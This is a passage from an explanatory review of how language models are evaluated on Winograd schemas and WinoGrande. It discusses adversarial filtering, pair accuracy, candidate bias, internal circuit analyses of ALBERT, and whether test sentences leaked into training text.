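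This produced 77,000 problems. Three other workers checked each one. It passed if most of them chose the intended answer, agreed that one option was clearly better, and could not find the answer from only the words around the blank. About 53,000, or 68%, passed.

Sakaguchi and colleagues then applied a filter called AFLite, which removes problems that simple classifiers find easy:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 5,000 of the problems, used another 1,000 to check it, and discarded all 6,000.
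2. They used this model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 problems into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. They trained 64 linear classifiers, which predict the answer from a weighted sum of those numbers. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 problems and made predictions for the others.
4. They ranked the problems by the share of these predictions that were right, and removed up to 500 of those with a share of at least 75%.
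5. They repeated the last two steps until a round removed fewer than 500 problems.

Only 12,282 problems remained, which they divided into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They put most of the rejected problems back into the larger training set. Elazar and colleagues used that larger set to train the RoBERTa model in the table, so its training data included thousands of problems that AFLite had rejected as too predictable.

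The filter found patterns that word counts miss. In one rejected pair, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting" in one sentence and "because he found them dull" in the other. "Exciting" has no special link with balls, but a program can match it by tone to the positive description of the balls, and match "dull" to the negative description of the blocks. Matching tone does not help with one pair that survived, about which of two boys who wake at different times has less time to get ready for school.

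Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by comparing the embeddings of problems whose answer was the first option with those of problems whose answer was the second. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.42 after a filter based on word-level PMI and 0.12 after AFLite. A large drop after AFLite was expected, since the measurement used the same embeddings as the filter, but the small drop after the PMI filter confirms that counting individual words would have left most of the pattern in place.

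### Whether bias inflated the older scores

Models did much worse on WinoGrande. A ranking ensemble of the kind that Trinh and Le had used scored 50.9%, about chance. RoBERTa fine-tuned on an older set of schema-like problems written by students scored 83.1% on WSC273 but only 58.9% on WinoGrande. People scored 94% on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that the field was probably overestimating machine common sense, because models could solve the older tests partly through accidental patterns. They also left open how much of their own record score of 90.1% on WSC273 came from such patterns.

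The drop alone is weak evidence for this. AFLite keeps the problems that a set of classifiers fails on, whatever the reason for the failure, so the filtered test will be harder even if the original had few accidental cues. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) applies the filter to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and reports that the best model's accuracy fell by nearly 21 points. Some of the removed photographs may have contained misleading cues, but others may have been easy to classify because they were clear.

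The problems a filter removes also depend on the model it uses. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) compares filters based on weaker and stronger models. Filters with stronger models tended to remove more problems in the first round. They also left fewer problems at the end on two commonsense tests, but not consistently on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Properties of the problems themselves, such as accidental cues, would not change with the filter.

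The *Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024) is even more selective. Experts wrote schemas in which the wrong candidate has the stronger association with the sentence, and in which a base language model gave the wrong answer. This set shows that association can mislead a model, but we can't use it to estimate how often association decides an ordinary schema, because the experts looked for failures.

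According to a footnote in the WinoGrande paper, BERT and RoBERTa both scored at chance when Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned them on only the 9,248 filtered training problems. Yet RoBERTa reached 74.7% on the same test after training on 10,234 problems drawn from the unfiltered set. Some of this difference may come from failed training runs, which are common with these models. If the rest is real, RoBERTa learned something from the easy problems that also worked on the hard ones. Either the filtered test still contains weaker versions of the same patterns, or the filter removed examples that could have helped a model learn useful facts and skills.

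Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that filtering is bound to remove common sense along with accidental cues if it goes far enough. They use the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Neither input predicts the result alone, but both together determine it. If we add examples until even the combination doesn't predict the result, there is nothing left to learn. Schemas are similar, since "trophy" and "big" settle the answer only in combination with the rest of the sentence, and a filter that removed every predictive combination would also remove the ones that depend on common sense.

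Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend the simpler associations. "A statue that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too large" is usually true, and a reader with no other information should assume it, even though someone could describe a suitcase for which it is false. By the same reasoning, the monkey problem partly tests whether a model knows that animals play with things they find exciting. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that filtering can remove some misleading patterns. Their argument is mainly about training data and is weaker for test data, which models don't need to learn from. But it still undermines the assumption that everything AFLite removed was bias.

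### What survived the filter

Kocijan and colleagues think WinoGrande's filter, AFLite, left too many bad problems. It often removed only one sentence of a pair, and a sentence without its twin no longer protects against rules that ignore the special word. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the problems in the filtered set were unpaired, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. Elazar and colleagues' count supports the higher figure, since they found only 568 paired sentences among the 1,267 development problems.

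The unpaired problems also seem easier. Elazar and colleagues' RoBERTa scored 78.3% on the whole development set and 71.5% on the paired sentences, which implies about 84% on the unpaired ones. They suggested the unpaired sentences may contain more cues. The usual WinoGrande score, which includes both kinds, may therefore slightly overstate a model's ability.

Other problems are badly written. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the answer is that the tablecloths "were square", which is already stated in the sentence. In another, two men chose knives over guns for a duel because one of the weapons "could partially injure them". *WinoWhat* (2025), a paraphrased version of the validation set, leaves out sentences with grammatical errors and other faults. Such problems make the test less reliable, but the 94% human score and the 5% error rate that Ojastu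 and colleagues found suggest that they are a small minority.

Kocijan and colleagues also say that association can solve many of the surviving sentences. In their example, a doctor diagnoses "Justin with bipolar and Robert with anxiety", and the question is which of them "had terrible nerves recently". "Anxiety" and "nerves" are strongly associated. Kocijan and colleagues don't count such problems. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that RoBERTa scored 50.0% on the test set when trained and tested on only the words around the blank. That result rules out widespread associations between the candidates and those words, but not associations like this one, where the cue is earlier in the sentence.

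Elazar and colleagues' controls would also fail to detect the association between "anxiety" and "nerves", because each control removes the words that connect Robert with anxiety. Without those words, the association isn't enough to answer the question, since it holds whichever man has the diagnosis. A model that uses it must also keep track of who was diagnosed with what.

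## Whether the choice depends on the word that flips the answer

The twin sentences of a schema differ only in the special word, so a model can answer both correctly only if its choice depends on that word. Most published scores are based on each sentence separately, so they can't be used to check for this dependence. Researchers have looked for it by scoring twins together, by measuring how far the special word shifts a model's probabilities, and by tracing the word's effect through the model's internal calculations.

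### Scoring the twins together

Abdou and colleagues argued for pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. Their example was a schema about a man who couldn't lift his son because "he" was so heavy, or so weak. Someone who understands why "he" means the son when the word is "heavy" should also understand why "he" means the man when the word is "weak."

Guessing independently on each sentence gives an expected pair accuracy of ½ × ½ = 25%. Ignoring the special word gives zero, because the model then chooses the same answer for both sentences. Both strategies have an expected single accuracy of 50%, and neither requires any knowledge of the schemas.

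A simple identity connects the two measures. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, O the share with exactly one right, and W the share with both wrong. These add up to 1, and single accuracy is S = R + O/2. Doubling S gives 2R + O, which equals R + (1 − W), so:

R − W = 2S − 1

Pair accuracy is therefore at least 2S − 1 and at most S. A system with 90% single accuracy must solve between 80% and 90% of pairs, but one with 60% could solve anywhere from 20% to 60%. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on WSC273, so it must have solved at least three quarters of the pairs.

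The guarantee is weaker for WinoGrande because many of its problems have no twin. *WinoWhat* reports single accuracies of 87.5% for GPT-4, which received solved examples, and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B. If these scores are for the 1,267 development problems, which include 284 complete pairs, GPT-4 made about 158 errors. Even if each error fell in a different pair, GPT-4 would have solved about 126 pairs, or 44%. The same calculation guarantees only 27% for Gemma. Both models probably solved many more pairs than these minimums, but we can't confirm that from single accuracy alone.

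### Choosing the special word instead of the candidate

Elazar and colleagues also reported pair accuracy for the masked models they tested by hiding the special word, without fine-tuning. A model that prefers "large" to "small" after both "the trophy is too" and "the suitcase is too" gets one twin right, so the baselines are the same as before.

The table gives their single and pair accuracies, along with the share of pairs with both answers wrong, which is calculated from the identity. Their percentages are consistent with 92 pairs from WSC273 and 144 from WinoGrande.

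| Model | WSC273: single | Both right | Both wrong | WinoGrande: single | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| BERT-base | 56.5% | 15.2% | 2.2% | 53.1% | 11.1% | 4.9% |
| BERT-large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 1.1% | 55.6% | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 63.0% | 27.2% | 1.1% | 56.3% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 0% | 54.9% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
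| ALBERT-base | 55.4% | 13.0% | 2.2% | 52.8% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 0% | 58.7% | 20.8% | 3.5% |

Every model solved fewer than 25% of the WinoGrande pairs, and Elazar and colleagues concluded that all the models "perform randomly". They acknowledged that RoBERTa-large and ALBERT-xxlarge did much better on WSC273, even without the 37 associative sentences. But they trusted WinoGrande more because they had found fewer leftover cues in it.

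The columns for wrong pairs do not fit random guessing, which would get both twins wrong as often as it got both right. On WinoGrande, ALBERT-xxlarge got both right in 30 pairs and both wrong in only five. In the other 109 pairs, it chose the same special word after both candidates. It seldom changed its answer, but 30 of its 35 changes were correct. If changes were equally likely to be right or wrong, a result at least that good would occur about once in 90,000 tries.

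The other models show the same pattern. Together, the six models changed their answers 138 times on WinoGrande, and 114 of those changes (83%) were correct. On WSC273, RoBERTa-large changed its answer in 44 pairs and ALBERT-xxlarge in 53, and every change was correct. After Elazar and colleagues removed the associative sentences, neither model answered both sentences of any pair incorrectly.

The 25% baseline is the wrong comparison for these models because it assumes a system that changes its answer in half of all pairs. ALBERT-xxlarge did so in about a quarter of the WinoGrande pairs, and RoBERTa-large in about 15%. A better baseline is a system that changes its answer as often as the model does, but at random, which would get half of those changes right.

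This arithmetic contradicts the claim that pretraining had taught the models nothing relevant to WinoGrande. Choosing the same word in three quarters of the pairs is still a serious failure, since the candidate should determine which word fits. Elazar and colleagues also suggested that WinoGrande's unnatural wording might explain some of the low scores. One training problem compares a "steel property" with a "wooden property", phrases that would rarely appear in pretraining text.

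RoBERTa solved twice as many WSC273 pairs as BERT-large but the same number of WinoGrande pairs. WinoGrande's filter relied on RoBERTa's embeddings, so it may have put RoBERTa at a further disadvantage by removing more of the problems that suited that model.

Fine-tuning made RoBERTa-large change its answer much more often. Elazar and colleagues trained it on WinoGrande in the hidden-word format, and it reached 70.1% single accuracy and 65.0% pair accuracy on a slightly larger group of development problems. The identity implies that it got both twins wrong in 24.9% of pairs. It therefore changed its answer in about 90% of pairs, up from 15% before training, but only 72% of the changes were correct, down from 82%.

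As with BERT's learning curve, pair accuracy rose from 12.5% to 65.0% partly because the model changed its answer between the two sentences of a pair more often. The model also got better at choosing the right word, since its single accuracy rose by 15 points, but the number of pairs with two wrong answers grew too. Reporting the shares of pairs with two right answers and with two wrong answers would distinguish a model that chooses better from one that only changes its answer more often.

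### Preferences that remain in both twins

A model may give the same answer to both twins, even if the special word affects it, because of candidate bias, a preference for one candidate that does not depend on the special word. Abdou and colleagues looked for this bias in BERT by hiding the special word. This makes the twins identical, and nothing in the remaining sentence is supposed to favour either candidate.

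BERT nevertheless tended to give the higher probability to the candidate mentioned second. It did so in 66.9% of the sentences whose candidates could be swapped, and in 70.4% of them after the swap, so the tendency did not come from particular names or nouns.

In passive versions of the sentences, BERT chose the second candidate only 38.1% of the time. The passive usually moves the person or thing acted on to the front, so Abdou and colleagues took the results as a sign that BERT favours the noun in the object role, wherever it appears.

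Their analysis also found many schemas in which a bias outweighed the special word. They took the 15% of sentences in which BERT most strongly favoured the correct candidate and the 15% in which it most strongly favoured the wrong one. The schemas in the two groups overlapped by 50% to 60%. The most extreme case begins "Alice looked for her friend Jade in the crowd". In one twin "she" always has good luck, which points to Alice, and in the other "she" always wears a red turban, which points to Jade. BERT strongly favoured Alice in both. Alice's name appears again later in the sentence, which may have made it easier for BERT to predict.

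Abdou and colleagues also compared the probability of each candidate when it was the right answer with its probability when it was the wrong one. The rank correlation was about 0.75, where 1 would mean the candidates were in the same order both times. They considered this further evidence that BERT often ignores the special word.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence than the overlap. It is calculated across candidates from different schemas, and some nouns are far more common than others. A common name might have a probability of 0.4 when it is the correct answer and 0.2 when it is wrong, while a rare noun might have 0.004 and 0.002. The ranking of candidates would hardly change between correct and wrong answers, even though the special word doubled each candidate's probability, so BERT could solve many schemas and still produce a correlation of 0.75.

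### Whether the special word moves the preference

Candidate bias and the effect of the special word can be separated with a little algebra. Call the candidates A and B. Let d₁ be the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's in the twin where A is correct, and let d₂ be the same quantity in the twin where B is correct. A positive value means that the model favours A. Now define:

m = (d₁ + d₂) / 2 and h = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

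The average, m, is the preference that remains across both twins. The half-difference, h, measures how far the special word moves the preference in the right direction. Since d₁ = m + h and d₂ = m − h, the possible results are:

- The model gets both twins right if h is greater than the size of m.
- It gets both wrong if h is negative and larger in size than m.
- It picks the same candidate twice if m is larger in size than h.

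A pair passes the direction test if h is positive. Under full scoring, the worked trophy example fails as a pair but passes this test, because "big" moves the odds towards the trophy without making it the more probable candidate. The test is lenient, since even a tiny shift counts. It also relies on the twins having different answers, so a program could get the same score by comparing the two sentences and assigning A to the one where A does relatively better. A model whose small shifts had nothing to do with meaning would pass half the time.

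In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) reported both measures on 200 pairs, 38 from a published set of Winograd schemas and 162 from WinoGrande. The special word follows the pronoun in every pair. They scored masked models, without fine-tuning, by the gap-filling method, which is vulnerable to candidate bias.

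They also made grammar-only versions to check what the models do when no everyday knowledge is available. In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't [successful/available]", they changed "Paul" to "They", hid the special word, and used "weren't" in one twin and "wasn't" in the other, so that the verb alone determined the answer.

| Who answered | Pair accuracy | Direction test | Pair accuracy, grammar only | Direction test, grammar only |
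|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 15.5% | 65.0% | 81.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa-large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% | 99.0% |
| ALBERT-base | 12.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 95.5% |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 18.5% | 59.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4, reasoning first | 67.3% | – | – | – |
| People | 94.1% | – | – | – |

ALBERT-xxlarge solved 63 of the 200 ordinary pairs, but the special word moved its preference in the right direction in 163 (81.5%). In 100 of those 163, the shift was too small to overcome the candidate bias. Chance would give 50% on this direction test, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain ALBERT-xxlarge's 81.5% but could explain ALBERT-base's 56.0%.

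The grammar-only results show how much candidate bias can lower pair accuracy. The verb moved RoBERTa-large's preference the right way in 99% of pairs, but the model solved only 64% of them. Its probabilities therefore reflected the difference between singular and plural verbs even in most of the pairs it failed. Likewise, low pair accuracy on ordinary schemas doesn't show that a model's probabilities contain no relevant information.

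However, someone who uses a model to resolve pronouns needs the right answer, and a small shift toward it isn't enough. Pair accuracy tests whether the scoring method produces correct, consistent choices, while the direction test can detect an influence that doesn't show in the final choices.

The direction test also helps connect the two ways of hiding words. Suppose a model assigns consistent probabilities to all four combinations of "trophy" or "suitcase" with "big" or "small". The special word moves the preference the right way exactly when:

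P(trophy, big) × P(suitcase, small) > P(suitcase, big) × P(trophy, small)

The same inequality decides whether changing the candidate shifts the preference between "big" and "small" in the right direction. So the result doesn't depend on which word we hide, although the biases that affect pair accuracy do. A masked model's probabilities aren't guaranteed to be consistent, so the equivalence is only approximate for these models.

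Yamakoshi and colleagues collected about 20 judgements per sentence from 199 people, none of whom saw both twins of a pair, and report that 87% of answers were correct. Pair accuracy cannot exceed single accuracy on the same answers, so the human figure of 94.1% must describe people's pooled preferences, perhaps the majority choice for each sentence, which would be more reliable than an individual's answer.

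The researchers could not obtain GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it questions and sampled 50 written answers to each. Its results therefore do not come from probability ranking either. Letting it reason before answering raised its pair accuracy by 16 points.

### Following the special word through ALBERT

The probabilities show that the special word affects ALBERT's choice, but not how it does so. To investigate, Yamakoshi and colleagues swapped parts of the model's internal calculations between twin sentences.

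A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers (12 in ALBERT-xxlarge). The researchers ran the model on both twins and recorded the vectors. They then ran it on one twin again, but replaced a single vector with the corresponding one from the other twin. For example, they could give the comma in the "successful" sentence the vector it had in the "available" sentence. If the preference then moved from Paul towards George, that vector must have carried information that affected the choice.

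They measured the change with an odds ratio. If Paul were four times as probable as George before the swap and half as probable as George after it, the odds ratio would be 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. A ratio above 1 means the original vector supported the right answer. The main analysis covered the pairs that ALBERT solved in both the ordinary and grammar-only versions. There were apparently 58 of these, based on the statistical tests.

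Swapping the special word's vector in an early layer had a large effect. This was expected. The special word is the only difference between the twins, so a model that answers both correctly must pass information from that word to its prediction. Swaps at other layers and words are more informative because they show the path this information takes. The effect of swapping the special word began to fade around layer 9. Swaps began to have an effect at layer 6 for the hidden pronoun, layer 7 for other words in the sentence, and layer 9 for the candidates. In the sentence about Paul and George, swaps at "tried to call" and the comma were among those that had an early effect.

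The researchers then examined ALBERT's attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between positions. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with a key from every position, and brings in information, called values, from the positions whose keys match best. ALBERT has 64 heads and reuses the same ones in every layer, which makes it easier to follow one head through the model.

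Swapping the output of a single head had a detectable effect for 23 of the 64. The rough sequence was:

1. Heads 8 and 11 carried information from the special word to other parts of the sentence.
2. Heads 45 and 53 brought information to the two candidates.
3. In the final layer, head 60 directed attention from the hidden pronoun to one candidate, which determined the prediction.

In the grammar-only sentences, information moved more directly from the verb to the hidden pronoun. Swaps at the pronoun had the largest effect from about layer 7, and other words mattered much less. In the ordinary schemas, swaps at the candidates still had a larger effect than swaps at the pronoun as late as layer 11. Some heads took part in both tasks, but often in different layers. ALBERT therefore seems to process the special word and a plain grammatical cue in different but overlapping ways.

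A further control replaced the special word with a near-synonym, as in "accessible" and "available". Both versions have the same answer, and swapping vectors between them had no significant effect. This shows that not every change of word produces the same results, but it doesn't rule out word association, since synonyms tend to have similar associations. If a model chose a pie over a boat only because "tasty" is associated with pies, replacing "tasty" with "delicious" would not change its choice.

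Yamakoshi and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by comparing ALBERT's initial vectors for the special word and the two candidates, before the model had combined them with the rest of the sentence. Choosing the more similar candidate solved only nine or ten of the 63 pairs that ALBERT solved, so similarity between words cannot explain most of its successes. But like the word-counting program in the previous section, this check would miss associations that involve phrases.

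The main analysis was also limited to pairs that ALBERT solved, although adding pairs that it passed only on the direction test produced similar effects. The largest RoBERTa model showed a broadly similar flow of information through its layers, but the smaller models did not. Swapping one head at a time can miss a head if others do the same job, and can count heads separately when they work only in combination.

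A serious complication is that a network can contain more than one circuit, or small subset of the network, that carries out the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two circuits in GPT-2 for choosing which of two names should be the indirect object of a sentence. Each did this perfectly with the rest of the network's connections switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96. The heads found in ALBERT do affect its answers, but they may not be the only set that could support them.

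### Whether this is a situation model

Yamakoshi and colleagues looked for a situation model, psychology's term for a reader's representation of the people, things and relations that a text implies. Someone who reads that Paul tried to call George understands that the attempt might fail and that George might be busy, though the sentence mentions neither. This understanding would explain why "successful" fits Paul and "available" fits George.

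In ALBERT, information from the special word reaches the middle of the sentence before it affects the candidates, which is consistent with this idea. The model could be combining "available" with "tried to call" to work out who might be unavailable. But the swaps show only where the relevant information is, not what it represents. Each vector contains everything that differs between the twins at that point, which could include a relation between a caller and the person called, a link between "tried to call" and "available", or both.

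Yamakoshi and colleagues write that it "remains to be seen" whether the circuit is evidence of a genuine situation model, and add that resolving a pronoun might require only a very minimal one. A more demanding test would check whether the same internal change also alters the model's other predictions. If a vector represents that George is unavailable, moving it into another sentence about George should also affect predictions about whether he will answer the door. If it affects only the pronoun, the representation is much narrower than a reader's understanding of the situation.

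Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied a different pronoun task in which, as in a Winograd schema, changing one word changes the preferred reference. They gave models the beginning "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" and measured the probability of "them". They then changed "sister" to "bike", which makes "her" a better continuation because people don't usually wave at bikes.

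In Qwen3-1.7B, a head in layer 17 attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but in the other version its attention did not extend to "bike". Two heads in layer 23 then attended to the people the predicted pronoun would refer to. Dang and colleagues found a similar circuit in GPT-2-medium. The sequence resembles the one in ALBERT, which first combines information about the possible referents and later selects between them. However, a model could tell the two versions apart by learning that people wave at people, the kind of selectional restriction the designers of Winograd schemas tried to exclude. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuit may do more than resolve references.

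*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a close parallel to candidate bias. Its texts refer to a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", then return to the technician. The model should use "they" again, but it might repeat "she", the most recent pronoun, or choose "he" because of a stereotype about technicians. The researchers found competing internal signals for all three options in the models they examined.

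In a simple formula fitted to the predictions of ten models, recency and stereotype accounted for most of the fit. Leaving out the link between the technician and "they" made little difference, and sometimes improved the fit. The correct information could still be present when a model gave the wrong answer. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single attention head that copied recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. That test had only 50 examples, but the change is too large to be luck.

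These texts state which pronoun belongs to the technician, so the task requires memory for the text, not everyday knowledge. The result still illustrates what the direction test suggests about schemas, that a model may have the information needed for the right answer while a stronger preference determines its choice.

Researchers have not settled whether models build situation models in general. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) describes the evidence for structured internal representations as inconsistent across domains. Networks trained on Othello moves do represent the state of the board, but the paper notes that much of the research on how language models track people and things uses artificial tasks that may not resemble ordinary stories.

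People may also rely less on such structured representations than the term "situation model" suggests. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday problems, some of which differed by one word. For example, when Ali turns on the stove, soup on the stove gets warmer, but soup on the table gets colder. Both people and models did well on the stove version and often failed the table version. Across all the problems, people averaged 71%, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%.

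The researchers then found that models had some neurons, the small units that make up a network, that responded to a problem's structure and others that responded to its particular content. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced the similarity between a model's answers and people's more than disturbing the structure-sensitive ones did. That similarity includes shared mistakes, so the result doesn't show which neurons produce correct answers. But it does make an inconsistent answer weaker evidence of a lack of everyday knowledge. The people who expected the soup on the table to get warmer presumably knew that a stove heats only what is on it.

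## Whether the answers depend on wording the model has already seen

A model whose answer changes correctly between twins might still be relying on memorized text. If its training text included an article about the test saying that the trophy is what's too big, the model could solve that schema without any information about suitcases. Researchers have therefore searched training text for the test sentences and reworded the sentences to see whether scores fall.

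### Test sentences in the training text

Trinh and Le ran into this problem in 2018 when they ranked Common Crawl documents by their resemblance to the test questions. One extremely high-ranking document contained some of their 122 pronoun disambiguation problems, and they removed it.

They used the same ranking to build STORIES. For each document, they compared its phrases of one to four words with those in the questions, and gave longer phrases more weight:

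Similarity = [ F₁(1) + 2F₁(2) + 3F₁(3) + 4F₁(4) ] / 10

F₁(n) is high when many of the document's n-word phrases appear in the questions and many of the questions' phrases appear in the document. A perfect match would score 1. Trinh and Le kept the top 0.1% of documents. The best of these, a story about a boy who whips a pony for refusing to jump a gate, scored only 0.083.

A page listing the test questions would probably have scored much higher, so STORIES is unlikely to contain one. A long article that quotes a single schema could have gone unnoticed, since one sentence barely affects the score of a long document. Trinh and Le used the test questions, but not the answers, to choose the text, so the models trained on STORIES had an advantage over models trained on general text. RoBERTa's developers later included STORIES in its pretraining text, so even its scores without fine-tuning come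 from a model trained on text chosen to resemble WSC273.

After training GPT-3, OpenAI checked its training text for overlap with test questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that 45% of the Winograd sentences overlapped, and that accuracy on the remaining "clean" sentences was 2.6% lower than on the full set. If this means 2.6 points below GPT-3's 88.3%, the model got about 86% of the clean sentences right and about 91% or 92% of the others. The gap between these groups, of roughly 150 and 123 sentences, is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be luck. Either way, 86% on the clean sentences is far above chance.

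Open collections of training text contain many of the schemas too. According to figures cited in *WinoWhat*, 58.2% of WSC273 appears in RedPajama, a public reconstruction of the training text for Meta's LLaMA models, and about 30% appears in the Pile, the training text for a series of models called Pythia. A model that answered the copied sentences from memory and guessed on the rest would score about 79% with RedPajama and 65% with the Pile. With partial scoring, the largest LLaMA model scored 91% on a sample of 100 sentences from WSC273, and the largest Pythia model scored 79%. Both scores are higher than memory and guessing would produce, even if the models answered every copied sentence correctly.

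LLaMA models had more exposure to the schemas than Pythia models did, so comparing the two series gives a rough test of whether exposure helps. On the schema sample, LLaMA models led Pythia models of similar size by eight or nine points. They also led by nine points on WinoGrande's validation problems, almost none of which appear in either collection. LLaMA's greater exposure therefore gave it no visible extra advantage on the schemas, though an effect of several points could easily go undetected in a sample of only 100 sentences.

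### Similar sentences and exact copies

A search for exact copies misses sentences that describe the same situation in slightly different words. In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) searched for these too. They identified the two main verb phrases in each test sentence, such as "couldn't lift" and "was so heavy" in "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy". A training sentence counted as a match only if it contained both phrases, in the same order and within ten words of each other.

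Emami and colleagues then scored the matches with BM25, a search-engine formula that gives higher scores for shared words, especially rare ones, and adjusts for sentence length. A sentence about someone who "couldn't lift it because it was so heavy" scored 36.1, and an exact copy of the schema sentence scored 43.0. They called a test sentence "overlapping" if the search found any match.

They tested two fine-tuned models, so their results do not measure probability ranking directly. BERT got 79.2% of the 53 overlapping WSC273 sentences right and 69.5% of the other 220. RoBERTa, whose larger training collection included STORIES, got 91.7% of 252 overlapping sentences right and 85.7% of the other 21. They had fine-tuned RoBERTa on WNLI, which consists of recast Winograd schemas, and they searched that text for overlap too. This may help explain why they found matches for so many sentences.

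Emami and colleagues marked both gaps as statistically significant, but the standard chi-squared test on these counts gives p-values of about 0.16 and 0.36. In RoBERTa's smaller group, one more right answer would have raised accuracy from 85.7% to 90.5%. The consistency of the gaps across test sets is stronger evidence of a real effect. Emami and colleagues made the same comparison on two other test sets, including WinoGrande, and both models did better on the overlapping sentences every time, by two to six points.

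That pattern doesn't show that the models were recalling sentences, because the situations people often write about may also be easier to understand. Emami and colleagues acknowledged that the overlapping sentences could be easier for some reason other than retrieval or memory. If a model reads many sentences about people failing to lift heavy things and learns that heavy things are hard to lift, it is learning common sense from text, as Trinh and Le proposed.

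An exact copy of a schema sentence is more suspicious than a similar sentence, but it may be less useful to the model. The copy leaves "he" unresolved, so it gives no information about whether the man or the son was heavy. "Tom could not lift Melissa because she was so heavy" is less similar, but "she" can only be Melissa, so the sentence links heaviness to the person someone fails to lift. When the model ranks the two answers, the copy may raise the probability of "was so heavy" in that context, but there is no reason to expect a larger increase after "the son" than after "the man".

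Emami and colleagues used this argument about unresolved pronouns to explain one of their results. When they counted only matches that scored above 35, RoBERTa did 2.6 points worse on the overlapping sentences than on the others. They reported that 26 of the 29 sentences in this group had exact copies in the training text. However, their table gives the group's size as 236 for RoBERTa and six for BERT, and a gap of 2.6 points could easily be due to chance. The argument is therefore stronger than the data behind it.

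It also covers only copies of the schemas without their answers. Web pages about the challenge often give the answers, and Trinh and Le print the trophy sentence in their paper with "the trophy" in place of "it" and say that this is the right choice. A model trained on such pages could learn the answers to the most famous schemas.

Emami and colleagues also built a new test, KnowRef-60K, from Reddit comments that were not in the models' pretraining text. In one problem, Gordon plays baseball better than Joseph "but no one gives him any credit", and the answer is Gordon. RoBERTa scored 76.6% on about 3,000 of these problems, and did no better on the quarter with a match in its training text. That score is well below its 91.2% on WSC273, but the problems come from ordinary writing, which is often longer and messier than a schema. It is still far above chance on sentences the model is very unlikely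 to have seen.

### Changing names, tenses and clauses

If a model remembers particular sentences, small changes to them should lower its score. Abdou and colleagues changed the 285 sentences of WSC285 in seven ways that don't alter the right answer. In their example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him," they changed the tense, turned Sid and Mark into two pairs of people, replaced the men with Lucy and Emma, put the sentence in the passive, added a clause describing Sid, added the adverb "diligently", or renamed the men John and Jad. Where the candidates were not people with names, the last change used synonyms.

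They reported accuracy and stability, which is the share of sentences whose answer stayed the same after the change. The table gives both, in that order. RoBERTa appears twice, first as pretrained and then after fine-tuning on WinoGrande. The human answers are majority votes of three online workers.

| Change | Sentences | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 285 | 69.8% | 88.4% | 97.9% |
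| Tense | 281 | 69.4% / 91.5% | 89.3% / 96.1% | 96.8% / 96.7% |
| Singular or plural | 253 | 64.4% / 77.5% | 88.5% / 94.1% | 94.5% / 94.9% |
| Gender | 155 | 53.5% / 61.3% | 86.5% / 97.4% | 92.3% / 92.9% |
| Active or passive | 220 | 66.8% / 79.1% | 83.6% / 91.4% | 92.3% / 91.2% |
| Added clause | 283 | 68.6% / 83.7% | 86.9% / 92.2% | 91.2% / 91.1% |
| Added adverb | 283 | 69.6% / 89.8% | 88.7% / 94.7% | 95.4% / 96.1% |
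| Synonyms or new names | 285 | 57.5% / 68.8% | 89.1% / 96.1% | 96.1% / 96.1% |

Some changes couldn't be made to every sentence, so the rows cover different sets of sentences. RoBERTa's 53.5% after the gender change is based on only 155 sentences, so it is not directly comparable with its 69.8% on all 285. Stability doesn't have this problem, because it compares each changed sentence with its original.

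The last row covers all 285 sentences and is the clearest. RoBERTa got 199 right before the change and 164 after it, a drop of 35, while people got five fewer right. RoBERTa switched its answer in 89 sentences. Because each sentence has only two candidates, every switch makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so 62 right answers became wrong and 27 wrong answers became right. RoBERTa was right both times in only 137 sentences, or 48%.

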